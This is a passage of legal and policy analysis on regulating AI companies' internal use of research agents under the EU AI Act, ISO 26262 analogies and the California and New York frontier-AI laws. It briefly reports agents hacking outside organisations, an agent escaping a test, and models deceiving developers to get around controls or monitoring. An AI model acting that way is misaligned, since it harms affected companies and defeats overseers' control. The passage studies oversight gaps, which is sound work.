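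The standard allows suppliers to develop a "safety element out of context", a safety-related part not designed for a specific vehicle system. The supplier makes assumptions about what the part must do and how safe it must be. The chip maker might design for level D, for example, and assume that a separate circuit will take over if the processor stops responding. It documents these assumptions along with the evidence that the part meets them. The company that builds the processor into a braking system must then check that each assumption holds in that system. If the separate circuit is missing, someone has to change the braking system or the processor, or show that the difference does not matter.

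An AI company could treat an internal agent in the same way. The team that builds the agent would assume it will be put to demanding uses and test it for them. The team would also state the conditions its safety argument depends on, for example that the agent cannot edit the scheduler and that a person approves every large training run. Any other team wanting to use the agent would first have to confirm that these conditions hold. Under the draft guidelines, by contrast, the provider of a general-purpose system can avoid the high-risk class by naming the uses it forbids, without saying what would make the remaining uses safe.

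The comparison has limits. Engineers can test a processor against a specification that defines its correct behaviour. Nobody can write an equally complete specification for an agent that takes on any research task, so the list of assumptions would have gaps. ISO 26262 also deals with faults, not with parts that look for ways around the circuit meant to stop them. The car maker usually buys the processor from another company, so it has a reason to question the supplier's claims. In an AI company, the team that builds the agent and the team that uses it may answer to the same manager, who wants the experiments finished.

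## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and whether they reach internal use

The AI Act also places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class mainly because of its capabilities, regardless of its intended purpose. The model inside the Dublin company's research agent could qualify, even though Annex III does not list the agent's job. Lawyers still disagree about whether the duties apply to a model used only inside the company.

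### The systemic-risk class

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission counts losing control over the model as a systemic risk.

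Classification starts with training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and therefore belongs to the systemic-risk class.

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* classifies a model by whether it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, and uses compute only as a shortcut for that judgment. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

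Before designating a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the first three: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach in the EU market. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access.

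These criteria mix measures of hazard, such as test results, with measures of exposure, such as the number of users. A private model scores low on exposure, however dangerous it is. The criterion on tools could make up for this, since internal agents often have more powerful tools than public ones.

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. *Article 52* also requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Without this list, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the Commission ever designates a model below the training-compute threshold because of its capabilities.

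All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Article 55 requires the provider to maintain cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duties suit internal deployment well, because someone could steal a model's weights even if it has no customers.

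### Counting the operations

Under Recital 111 of the Act, the count of training computation includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning.

For an ordinary language model, engineers can estimate the compute for pre-training from its size. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to learn from, so:

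compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. A model with 150 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just below the threshold. But if the company then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

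An auditor can check a company's reported compute against its hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of capacity for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. They perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that reported a tenth of this would have to explain what else it used the chips for.

Companies often make smaller versions of a large model by distillation (training a small model to imitate the large one) or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely). Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider has to include the compute that went into the original when counting the smaller model's compute, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Otherwise a company could shrink a very capable model and report only the small amount of compute used to shrink it.

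According to WilmerHale, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after discovering that its model meets the condition. Article 52 also starts this period when the provider learns that the model *will* meet the condition, so a company that has booked the chips for a large training run may have to send the notice before the run ends. With the notice, the provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk.

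### Compute as a measure of hazard

Training compute is useful to a regulator because it is known early and is hard to dispute. A company has to reserve chips and estimate the cost before training starts, so it knows the figure before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. The figure can also be checked against invoices, electricity bills and usage logs, whereas laboratories may disagree for months about whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

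Compute is a much worse measure of hazard than tonnes of chlorine, though, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, while chlorine's toxicity stays the same. If the requirement fell by two thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, far below the threshold.

Some of a model's abilities also appear only in use. As Charnock and colleagues pointed out, a company can raise a model's abilities by using more compute to run it. For example, it can let the model attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. Training compute stays the same when staff give the model access to the cluster or start 50,000 copies that work together. These practices are routine in internal deployment, where a company has the most computing power to spare, so a threshold based on training compute misses the most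 there.

The Act partly addresses these problems by letting the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks as technology advances, and designate models that fall below the threshold. The criteria on autonomy, scalability and tools seem designed for cases that compute misses. A wrong presumption also does limited damage, because the provider of a huge but mediocre model can contest the classification. If the model is dangerous, the provider must assess its actual risks, and that assessment depends little on the compute figure. OSHA's threshold quantities for chemicals work in the same way.

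These answers are less convincing for a private model. The Commission can designate only a model it knows about, and the scientific panel is unlikely to issue an alert about a model its members have never seen. Below 10²⁵ FLOP, the presumption that would require the company to report the model doesn't apply. Still, the compute threshold, though crude, is more useful here than a refined test that only the company could apply, because companies must report when they meet it.

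### When the Act starts to apply

A model's class matters only if the Act applies to it. Most of the dispute over internal use comes from a few provisions in Articles 2 and 3:

| Provision | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Article 2(1) | The Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU. It also applies to deployers (users) of AI systems in the EU, and to foreign providers and deployers if someone uses the system's output in the EU. |
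| Article 2(6) | The Act does not apply to systems or models that someone developed and put into service specifically, and only, for scientific research and development. |
| Article 2(8) | It does not apply to research, testing or development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. |
| Article 3(9) | "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. |
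| Article 3(10) | "Making available on the market" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. |
| Article 3(11) | "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU. |
| Article 3(63) | A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks. The term excludes models in use for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. |

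The Act applies to AI *systems* when a company places them on the market or puts them into service, which includes using them itself. For general-purpose *models*, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. On a quick reading, the Act therefore does not cover a model that a company keeps to itself.

### Four ways to bring an internal system under the Act

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, examines four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal AI systems under the Act. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers these systems, and his arguments vary in strength.

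The first reading relies on the words "own use". Under it, a company that gives an agent to its staff in Dublin has supplied a system for its own use in the EU and thereby put it into service. One possible objection is that "supply", which the Act does not define, normally means handing a thing to someone else. Pistillo replies that other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available. The objection is also weak because supplying something for one's own use would make no sense if supply always required an outsider. Pistillo admits that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear, for instance when staff in Dublin use a system that runs on computers in Texas.

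The second reading treats internal use as placing the system on the market. Pistillo points to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, under which commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context, and to the EU's regulation on deforestation, which includes use in a trader's own business. An obvious objection is that nobody would ordinarily say a company had put a tool on the market by letting its own engineers use it. Another is that this reading would leave hardly any difference between the two triggers. Pistillo answers that one difference would remain, because putting into service also covers uses outside business. He concedes that doubts remain, and they are serious because lawmakers rarely define two terms separately to say nearly the same thing.

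On the third reading, the company is a deployer, because the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority and doesn't exclude a company that uses its own system. But Article 2(1)(b) covers only deployers established or located in the EU. Pistillo replies that the developer's location does not matter, so an American company's engineers in Dublin could bring a system built in California under the Act. Engineers in California could not do so on this reading.

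The fourth reading covers some of these engineers through the system's output. Suppose an agent in California designs experiments and the company sends the results to colleagues in Dublin, who use them. Pistillo argues that the Act would then apply even if the system is private, because the Act's description of output includes content, recommendations and decisions. This argument is stronger than the objection that lawmakers had a different case in mind, which could be based on Recital 22. The recital explains the rule as a way to stop EU companies from avoiding the Act by having work done abroad with a high-risk system, but the article's wording is broader than that example. A company could still avoid coverage under this reading by keeping the results out of the EU.

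Even if all four readings are correct, they bring only the *system* under the Act, and a system in scope is subject only to the duties for its class. The Dublin research agent is not high-risk, so its provider would have almost no duties for it as a system. The duties that address theft, sabotage and loss of control apply to the provider of a *model* with systemic risk.

### From the system to the model

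Pistillo gives two arguments that the Act covers the model itself. The first relies on the broad reading of "placing on the market", which has the weakness already described. The second, which he finds more persuasive, relies on a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law.

Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. This would close most of the gap between the two triggers. Model weights can do nothing by themselves, so before a model can do research, engineers have to connect it to an interface, computing power, the company's code and other tools, and the result is an AI system. Pistillo concludes that few useful internal models would remain outside the Act. One exception would be weights that nobody had yet built into a system.

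An earlier memorandum, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), listed the Act's wording on models among the possible objections to coverage. By May 2026, Pistillo instead counted internal models among the arguments for coverage. The Act's articles had not changed, so the argument still depends on how much legal weight a recital carries.

EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, as Pistillo explains. He relies on this rule to reject Recital 109, which might otherwise give a wider research exemption than Article 2(6). An AI company could use the same rule against him by arguing that Recital 97 expands the definition in Article 3(9), because building a model into a private tool does not make it available on any market. Pistillo would reply that the recital only clarifies the definition. That is a fair answer, but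 a court could accept either argument.

He also argues that excluding internal models would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's internal systems based on weaker, specialised models but not those based on its most capable general-purpose ones. That would be odd, but it supports his case less than he suggests. An internal system is subject to serious duties only if its use is on the high-risk list, and a recruitment tool stays on that list whatever kind of model it contains.

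Recital 97 also contains an exception that is AI companies' best argument that the rules do not reach internal use. The duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and people's rights are not affected. An internal research agent seems at first to fit this exception perfectly.

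Under the next sentence of the recital, however, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation" because of their potential for serious harm. On one reading, "always" cancels the exception for these models. On another, it means only that the exception doesn't apply once they are on the market in the ordinary sense. The first reading is better, because the sentence comes directly after the exception and would add very little if it only confirmed that the duties apply to models already on the market. For the most capable models, this sentence may be a stronger argument than any of Pistillo's four readings.

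The European Commission applies the duties for general-purpose models to some internal uses. Its *General FAQ* states that the duties extend to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or that affect people's rights in the EU. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways of placing a model on the market, and the law firm Freshfields includes use for internal processes in its summary of them, alongside apps and cloud services. On the Commission's reading, a model can therefore fall under the Act even if the company has never released it, but the Commission's statements do not settle what counts as essential.

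Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the rules. She thinks whether such models are covered is especially important if AI systems become able to create new versions of themselves autonomously. The question now has practical importance, since the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

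### Research on a model and research with a model

The Act has two research exemptions that are easy to confuse. Article 2(8) exempts research on a model before anyone puts it to use, while Article 2(6) exempts a model used for scientific research. An AI company that uses its latest model to design the next one may want to rely on both.

Pistillo argues that the research exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the period before deployment, so it ends when a company deploys a system internally, if that counts as putting the system into service. Recital 25 supports this reading because it requires compliance when a system is put into service as a result of such research.

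It is hard to identify the day when a model's development ends and its internal use begins, because the two can overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of deploying several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during the later part of training, with a growing number of staff using them. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 2(8) exempts everything from early planning to the last round of safety training, or only some of these stages.

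The words "specifically" and "sole" narrow the exemption in Article 2(6). On Pistillo's reading, a company must have developed the model or system for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. A general-purpose model that the legal department also uses to draft contracts would not qualify. Recital 25 confirms that other systems remain under the Act even if people use them for research. It also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes into use.

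The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to less than a tonne a year. Under REACH, product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. He derives two tests from this comparison, one of scale and one of purpose.

Some AI research passes both tests. Researchers sometimes train "model organisms", models given a deliberate fault such as a hidden objective, to study the fault safely. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings. Pistillo mentions an OpenAI experiment with models similar to the now outdated GPT-2, in which researchers forced most of the weights to zero to make the computations easier to disentangle. He classes training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems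 as product-oriented, along with techniques for using chips more efficiently.

Pistillo acknowledges problems with the comparison. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is certainly scientific, and it is very large. The EU's data protection law sets no limit on the scale of scientific research, and its broad definition includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court preferred that definition, much commercial AI research might be exempt. The test of purpose is also hard to apply, because a company may base its next product on a new learning method that its researchers studied only out of curiosity.

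A limit on scale would still be sensible, for the same reason as in a chemistry laboratory. The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute could serve as the equivalent of REACH's one-tonne limit. Few people would describe a model above that threshold as a laboratory sample, and a court could reasonably treat exceeding it as evidence that the work was no longer on a laboratory scale. However, Article 2(6) does not require this.

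The article may also contain a loophole, because it exempts "AI systems or AI models". A company could take a general-purpose model that was not developed specifically for research and build a separate system around it solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the word "or" might exempt that system from the Act, but he notes a contrary reading in another chapter of the same commentary.

### What companies promise in the Code of Practice

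The Act's duties for systemic-risk models are brief, so the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to fulfil them. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had not signed as of May 2026, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and can expect more requests for information.

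The Code's safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before it is placed on the market. Under the measures Pistillo quotes, signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must also treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. These commitments are therefore much closer to the rules on genetically modified microbes, which require assessment before work begins, than to ordinary product law.

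The Code also requires providers to allocate four roles within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This could help in Mylius's scenario, where the security team wants to shut down a suspicious agent but lacks the authority to insist. However, the company would have to give somebody the power to overrule the research managers, which resources alone do not guarantee.

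The Model Report is the detailed document that the authorities receive, and signatories promise to complete it before they place the model on the market. It must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the following six months, including with the help of other AI systems. A regulator would want this information about an internal research agent, but the agent may have been in use for months by the time the report arrives. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

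The most likely reason for the delay is legal. The Code explains duties that the Act creates, and most of these depend on market placement, so the Code could hardly set an earlier date for everyone. A second, practical reason is that a report on a half-trained model would soon be out of date, and a company that had to rewrite it for every version might spend more effort on the report than on the safeguards.

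Both reasons are good ones for a model that will be released to customers. If the company intends to keep the model for itself, it never places the model on the market in the ordinary sense, so the report never comes due. But if Pistillo's reading of Recital 97 is right, the company places the model on the market when it puts the agent into service internally, and the report is due before then. The deadline for the report, which is the most informative document in the system, therefore depends on the same unresolved sentence.

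A shorter notice at the start of internal use would avoid this. It could list the model's training compute, its permissions and the person responsible, with the full analysis to follow. Directive 2009/41 already has a similar rule for class 2 work in cleared laboratories.

### A model used only to speed up research

Suppose the model in the Dublin company's agent took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The company sells older models but uses this one only to speed up work on future models, by having it write code, run experiments and generate training data.

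Once researchers rely on the agent for real work, the company has put it into service in the EU for its own use, and the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applies. The exemption in Article 2(6) probably does not apply either, because the research is meant to improve products. Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market, because the company has built it into the agent.

The company's lawyers would first cite Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those models that are "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before market placement. Read literally, that wording fits this agent, which does only research and development. The counterargument is that the exclusion ends at market placement, which, under Recital 97, has already happened. The exclusion also makes more sense if it covers prototypes that researchers are still working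 on, rather than finished tools used for research and development.

The lawyers would then turn to the exception for internal processes and argue that the agent is not essential. The company's existing products run without it, and its researchers could build the next model by hand, only more slowly. An agent that saves each researcher an hour a day is hard to call essential. But the argument weakens as the agent takes over more of the work. Once it generates most of the training data and runs most of the experiments, the next product could not exist in a similar form without it. The argument would also be harder to make to a regulator if the company has told investors how much of its research its AI does.

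Because the model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would also have to explain why the word "always" in the recital does not cover it. The Act probably covers this model, but that conclusion rests on a recital, and a company could reasonably argue otherwise.

If the researchers and the agent were instead in California, and nobody in the EU used the agent or its results, the company would no longer be putting the agent into service in the EU, so the argument from Recital 97 would fail at its first step. None of the four readings would cover the agent either. If the company later sold the successor model in the EU, it would then have duties for the successor. Someone could argue that the successor is itself an output of the agent, but that would stretch the meaning of "output" a long way. This gap is serious because several leading developers do much of their work in the United States,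 and a stolen model or a corrupted successor could harm Europeans wherever the research took place.

Even in Dublin, the authorities can't act until they learn about the model. The Commission's AI Office has been able to ask since 2 August 2026, when it gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Christoph explains that the Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary, and require the provider to reduce the risks. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for withholding information or refusing access.

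These powers reduce but do not remove the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. The Dublin company is already a provider because of its older models, so the Office has a reason to contact it. But if the company believes that its private model is out of scope, it will not notify the Office, which may not know what to ask for. The unit that oversees systemic-risk models is also small. Christoph cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, an increase from current levels.

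The Office's strongest remedies were designed for products. It can restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, but if a model has no customers, there is no one to recall it from. For the Dublin agent, the Office would have to use its power to require safety measures, for example by making the company remove the agent's permission to launch training runs.

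## American laws and bills that address internal use

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed duties on companies before they started training very large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it took no account of where people would use the models. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has separate duties for models that a company uses internally. These duties can cover an agent that works only for its developer in California, which the EU AI Act probably does not cover.

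### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 classified models by the cost and computing power of their training. Developers would have had to meet several requirements "before beginning to initially train a covered model", according to the bill text quoted by Digital Trends. These included a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm by models under their direct control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding outside audits from 2028. Companies that operate large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and be able to cut off a training run.

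Because the duties began with training, a company could not have avoided them by not releasing a model. The rules on genetically modified microbes work in much the same way.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argues that size is a poor measure of danger because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. A law limited to the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

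The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint is fair. If small models can be just as dangerous, the law should cover more models and needs a better measure of hazard, but if only the setting matters, it should cover fewer systems and disregard model size.

Newsom seemed to prefer classifying AI systems by deployment context. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to focus only on AI that operates in high-risk settings and makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Such a bill would have been similar to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But the law he signed a year later again classifies models by training compute.

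### Should the law regulate uses or models?

People who want to regulate how AI is used argue that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. Hospitals know what happens when software recommends the wrong dose, and banks know what happens when it wrongly refuses a loan. Both already have regulators who understand their work. A law on models, by contrast, places duties on a developer whose customers may only be drafting letters.

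Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, makes a moderate version of this argument for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. She thinks managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. She argues that developers cannot manage these risks alone and should not be expected to. This is a good reason for sector rules, but it does not justify leaving the models themselves unregulated.

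Critics of the veto thought Newsom had exaggerated the burden. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarises most of the required safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it is and following it. A developer would have had to write a protocol for the model, but not for each letter the model drafted. Wiener worried mainly about what would happen without a law, because he considered the large companies' voluntary commitments admirable but unenforceable.

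Some dangers do not depend on any use that a regulator could list, and neither reply addresses this deeper difficulty. A thief who steals a model's weights gets the same file whether the company was using the model to write letters or to do research, and can put it to a new use.

Regulating by sector also leaves internal use without a regulator. The medicines authority can deal with AI in drug trials, but no comparable authority supervises research at AI companies. Howell's argument could fill this gap if lawmakers applied it consistently, because AI development is itself an industry that uses AI, often in its most capable form. Newsom's "high-risk environments" could likewise include a computing cluster on which an agent launches training runs. But he did not define the term, and the list European lawmakers wrote omits that use.

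### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the Dublin company's model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would not qualify.

As in the EU, the count includes later fine-tuning. It also explicitly includes reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), but the definition does not list generating synthetic training data, which the EU counts.

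A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to pass the threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law's main duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

The revenue test exempts small companies, but it can also miss a company that uses its models only internally, because revenue comes mostly from customers. Suppose investors give a new company $5 billion. It trains a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, sells nothing and uses the model to build a successor. With no revenue and no high-revenue parent company, it isn't a large frontier developer, however capable its model is. The main duties would apply to it only in the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that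 smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require further legislation.

Lawmakers also expected the definitions to become outdated, so from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns instead that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. The Department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to enact them.

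### What a company owes for internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party", so internal use is not deployment and does not require the transparency report that a company must publish when it releases a model. But large frontier developers have other duties that apply without any release.

The most important requirement is that the company publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company protects "unreleased model weights" and how it manages risks from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

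Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers a model's development and storage as well as its use and deployment.

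Suppose that a company in San Francisco has $2 billion in revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations for its own researchers. Its duties would arise as follows:

| Event | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Training starts | Publish a framework and follow it, if the company does not already have one |
| A few staff try the model | None specific to this step, unless the framework adds one |
| Researchers are about to use it extensively | Review the risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision |
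| Use continues | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| A critical safety incident occurs | Report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Customers get access | Publish a transparency report no later than the release |

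The company writes most of these rules itself. SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify how thorough an assessment must be, and the company can replace the three-month schedule for its summaries with its own. Breaking the framework violates the law, so precise commitments are binding, but a vague framework would be easy to obey. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

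Amendments weakened SB 53 shortly before it passed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they replaced public disclosure of assessments of internal models with confidential summaries, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer would not be fined under it for failing to report an incident.

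SB 53 has no general exemption for research. The compute threshold excludes nearly all academic work, and giving a model to an outside group mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. Otherwise, the duties on internal use apply regardless of purpose. They cover an agent that only designs experiments for the next model as well as one that drafts the company's contracts. The AI Act is much less clear, because lawyers could dispute whether such work is scientific research.

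### Incidents that need no report

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A company must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Suppose an internal agent escapes from a test and does $20 million of damage to another company's computers. Because nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, the developer has to report the incident only if the agent deceived it to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

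The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because companies should not hesitate to test for deception. The injury requirement is harder to defend for stolen weights, because the thief may not misuse them until months later and a report would be most useful before then. The law's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes property damage from stolen weights, but that definition only determines which employees the chapter protects.

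After AI agents hacked several companies in 2026, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials how to extend the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later amended it to match California's law more closely. As Kwon and Casper explain, its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to SB 53's. A New York company must also describe in its framework how it reviews risks before extensive internal use, and must send the state confidential summaries. The main differences lie elsewhere:

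| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Location | No geographic limit in the definitions | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
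| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who deal with the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act |
| Independent verification | None | None |

Registration is New York's most useful addition. Regulators need information before they can demand it, and requiring companies to identify themselves reduces this circular problem. But Kwon and Casper note that the register lists developers, not their internal systems. The state may know that a company exists but not that it has 50,000 copies of an unreleased agent writing code. A model trained and used entirely in California would also fall outside New York's law, at least until somebody in New York began to operate it.

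In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to try this because it has given the work to an office in its Department of Financial Services. If a company described the same internal model differently to two states, officials who shared its reports might notice.

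Illinois adopted a frontier AI law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two states' laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

All three laws let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In SB 53, this option applies only to incident reporting. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent, and the Office of Emergency Services must first approve it. A company could not use a federal rule on released models to avoid California's duties on internal use, unless Congress overrode the state law altogether.

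### How much use is "extensive"?

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the American and European rules on internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments at fixed points, and regulators' lack of information. Their best example of unclear scope is the word "extensively". Neither California nor New York defines it, so it could refer to the number of users, the amount of use, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results.

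A company with 2,000 employees might give a new model to 20 researchers, who run 5,000 copies of it day and night. Within a month, these copies could be writing most of the code for the next training run. The model's use is limited if measured by headcount, since only 1% of the staff use it, but extensive if measured by computing time or by the company's dependence on it. A company that wanted to postpone its review could write the headcount measure into its framework.

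Assessments made at fixed points become outdated because companies keep changing their internal models. California and New York rely on regular summaries and on each company's own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. If each daily adjustment is too small to meet those criteria, the company may not have to disclose anything until the next summary. The state then receives only the summary, not the test results behind it.

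The lack of information about internal use is the hardest gap to close. Incident reports cover failures, but not the normal operations that preceded them. Whistleblowers can reveal more, if they recognise the danger and are willing to risk their careers. California's AI-specific whistleblower protections mainly cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who works with an AI agent every day may be the first to notice something odd, but must usually rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

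To clarify the scope, Kwon and Casper consider starting the duties when a system does important work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or operates with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company to report honestly. Another possibility is to start the duties when the total computing power used to *run* a model internally passes a limit, which is easier to verify.

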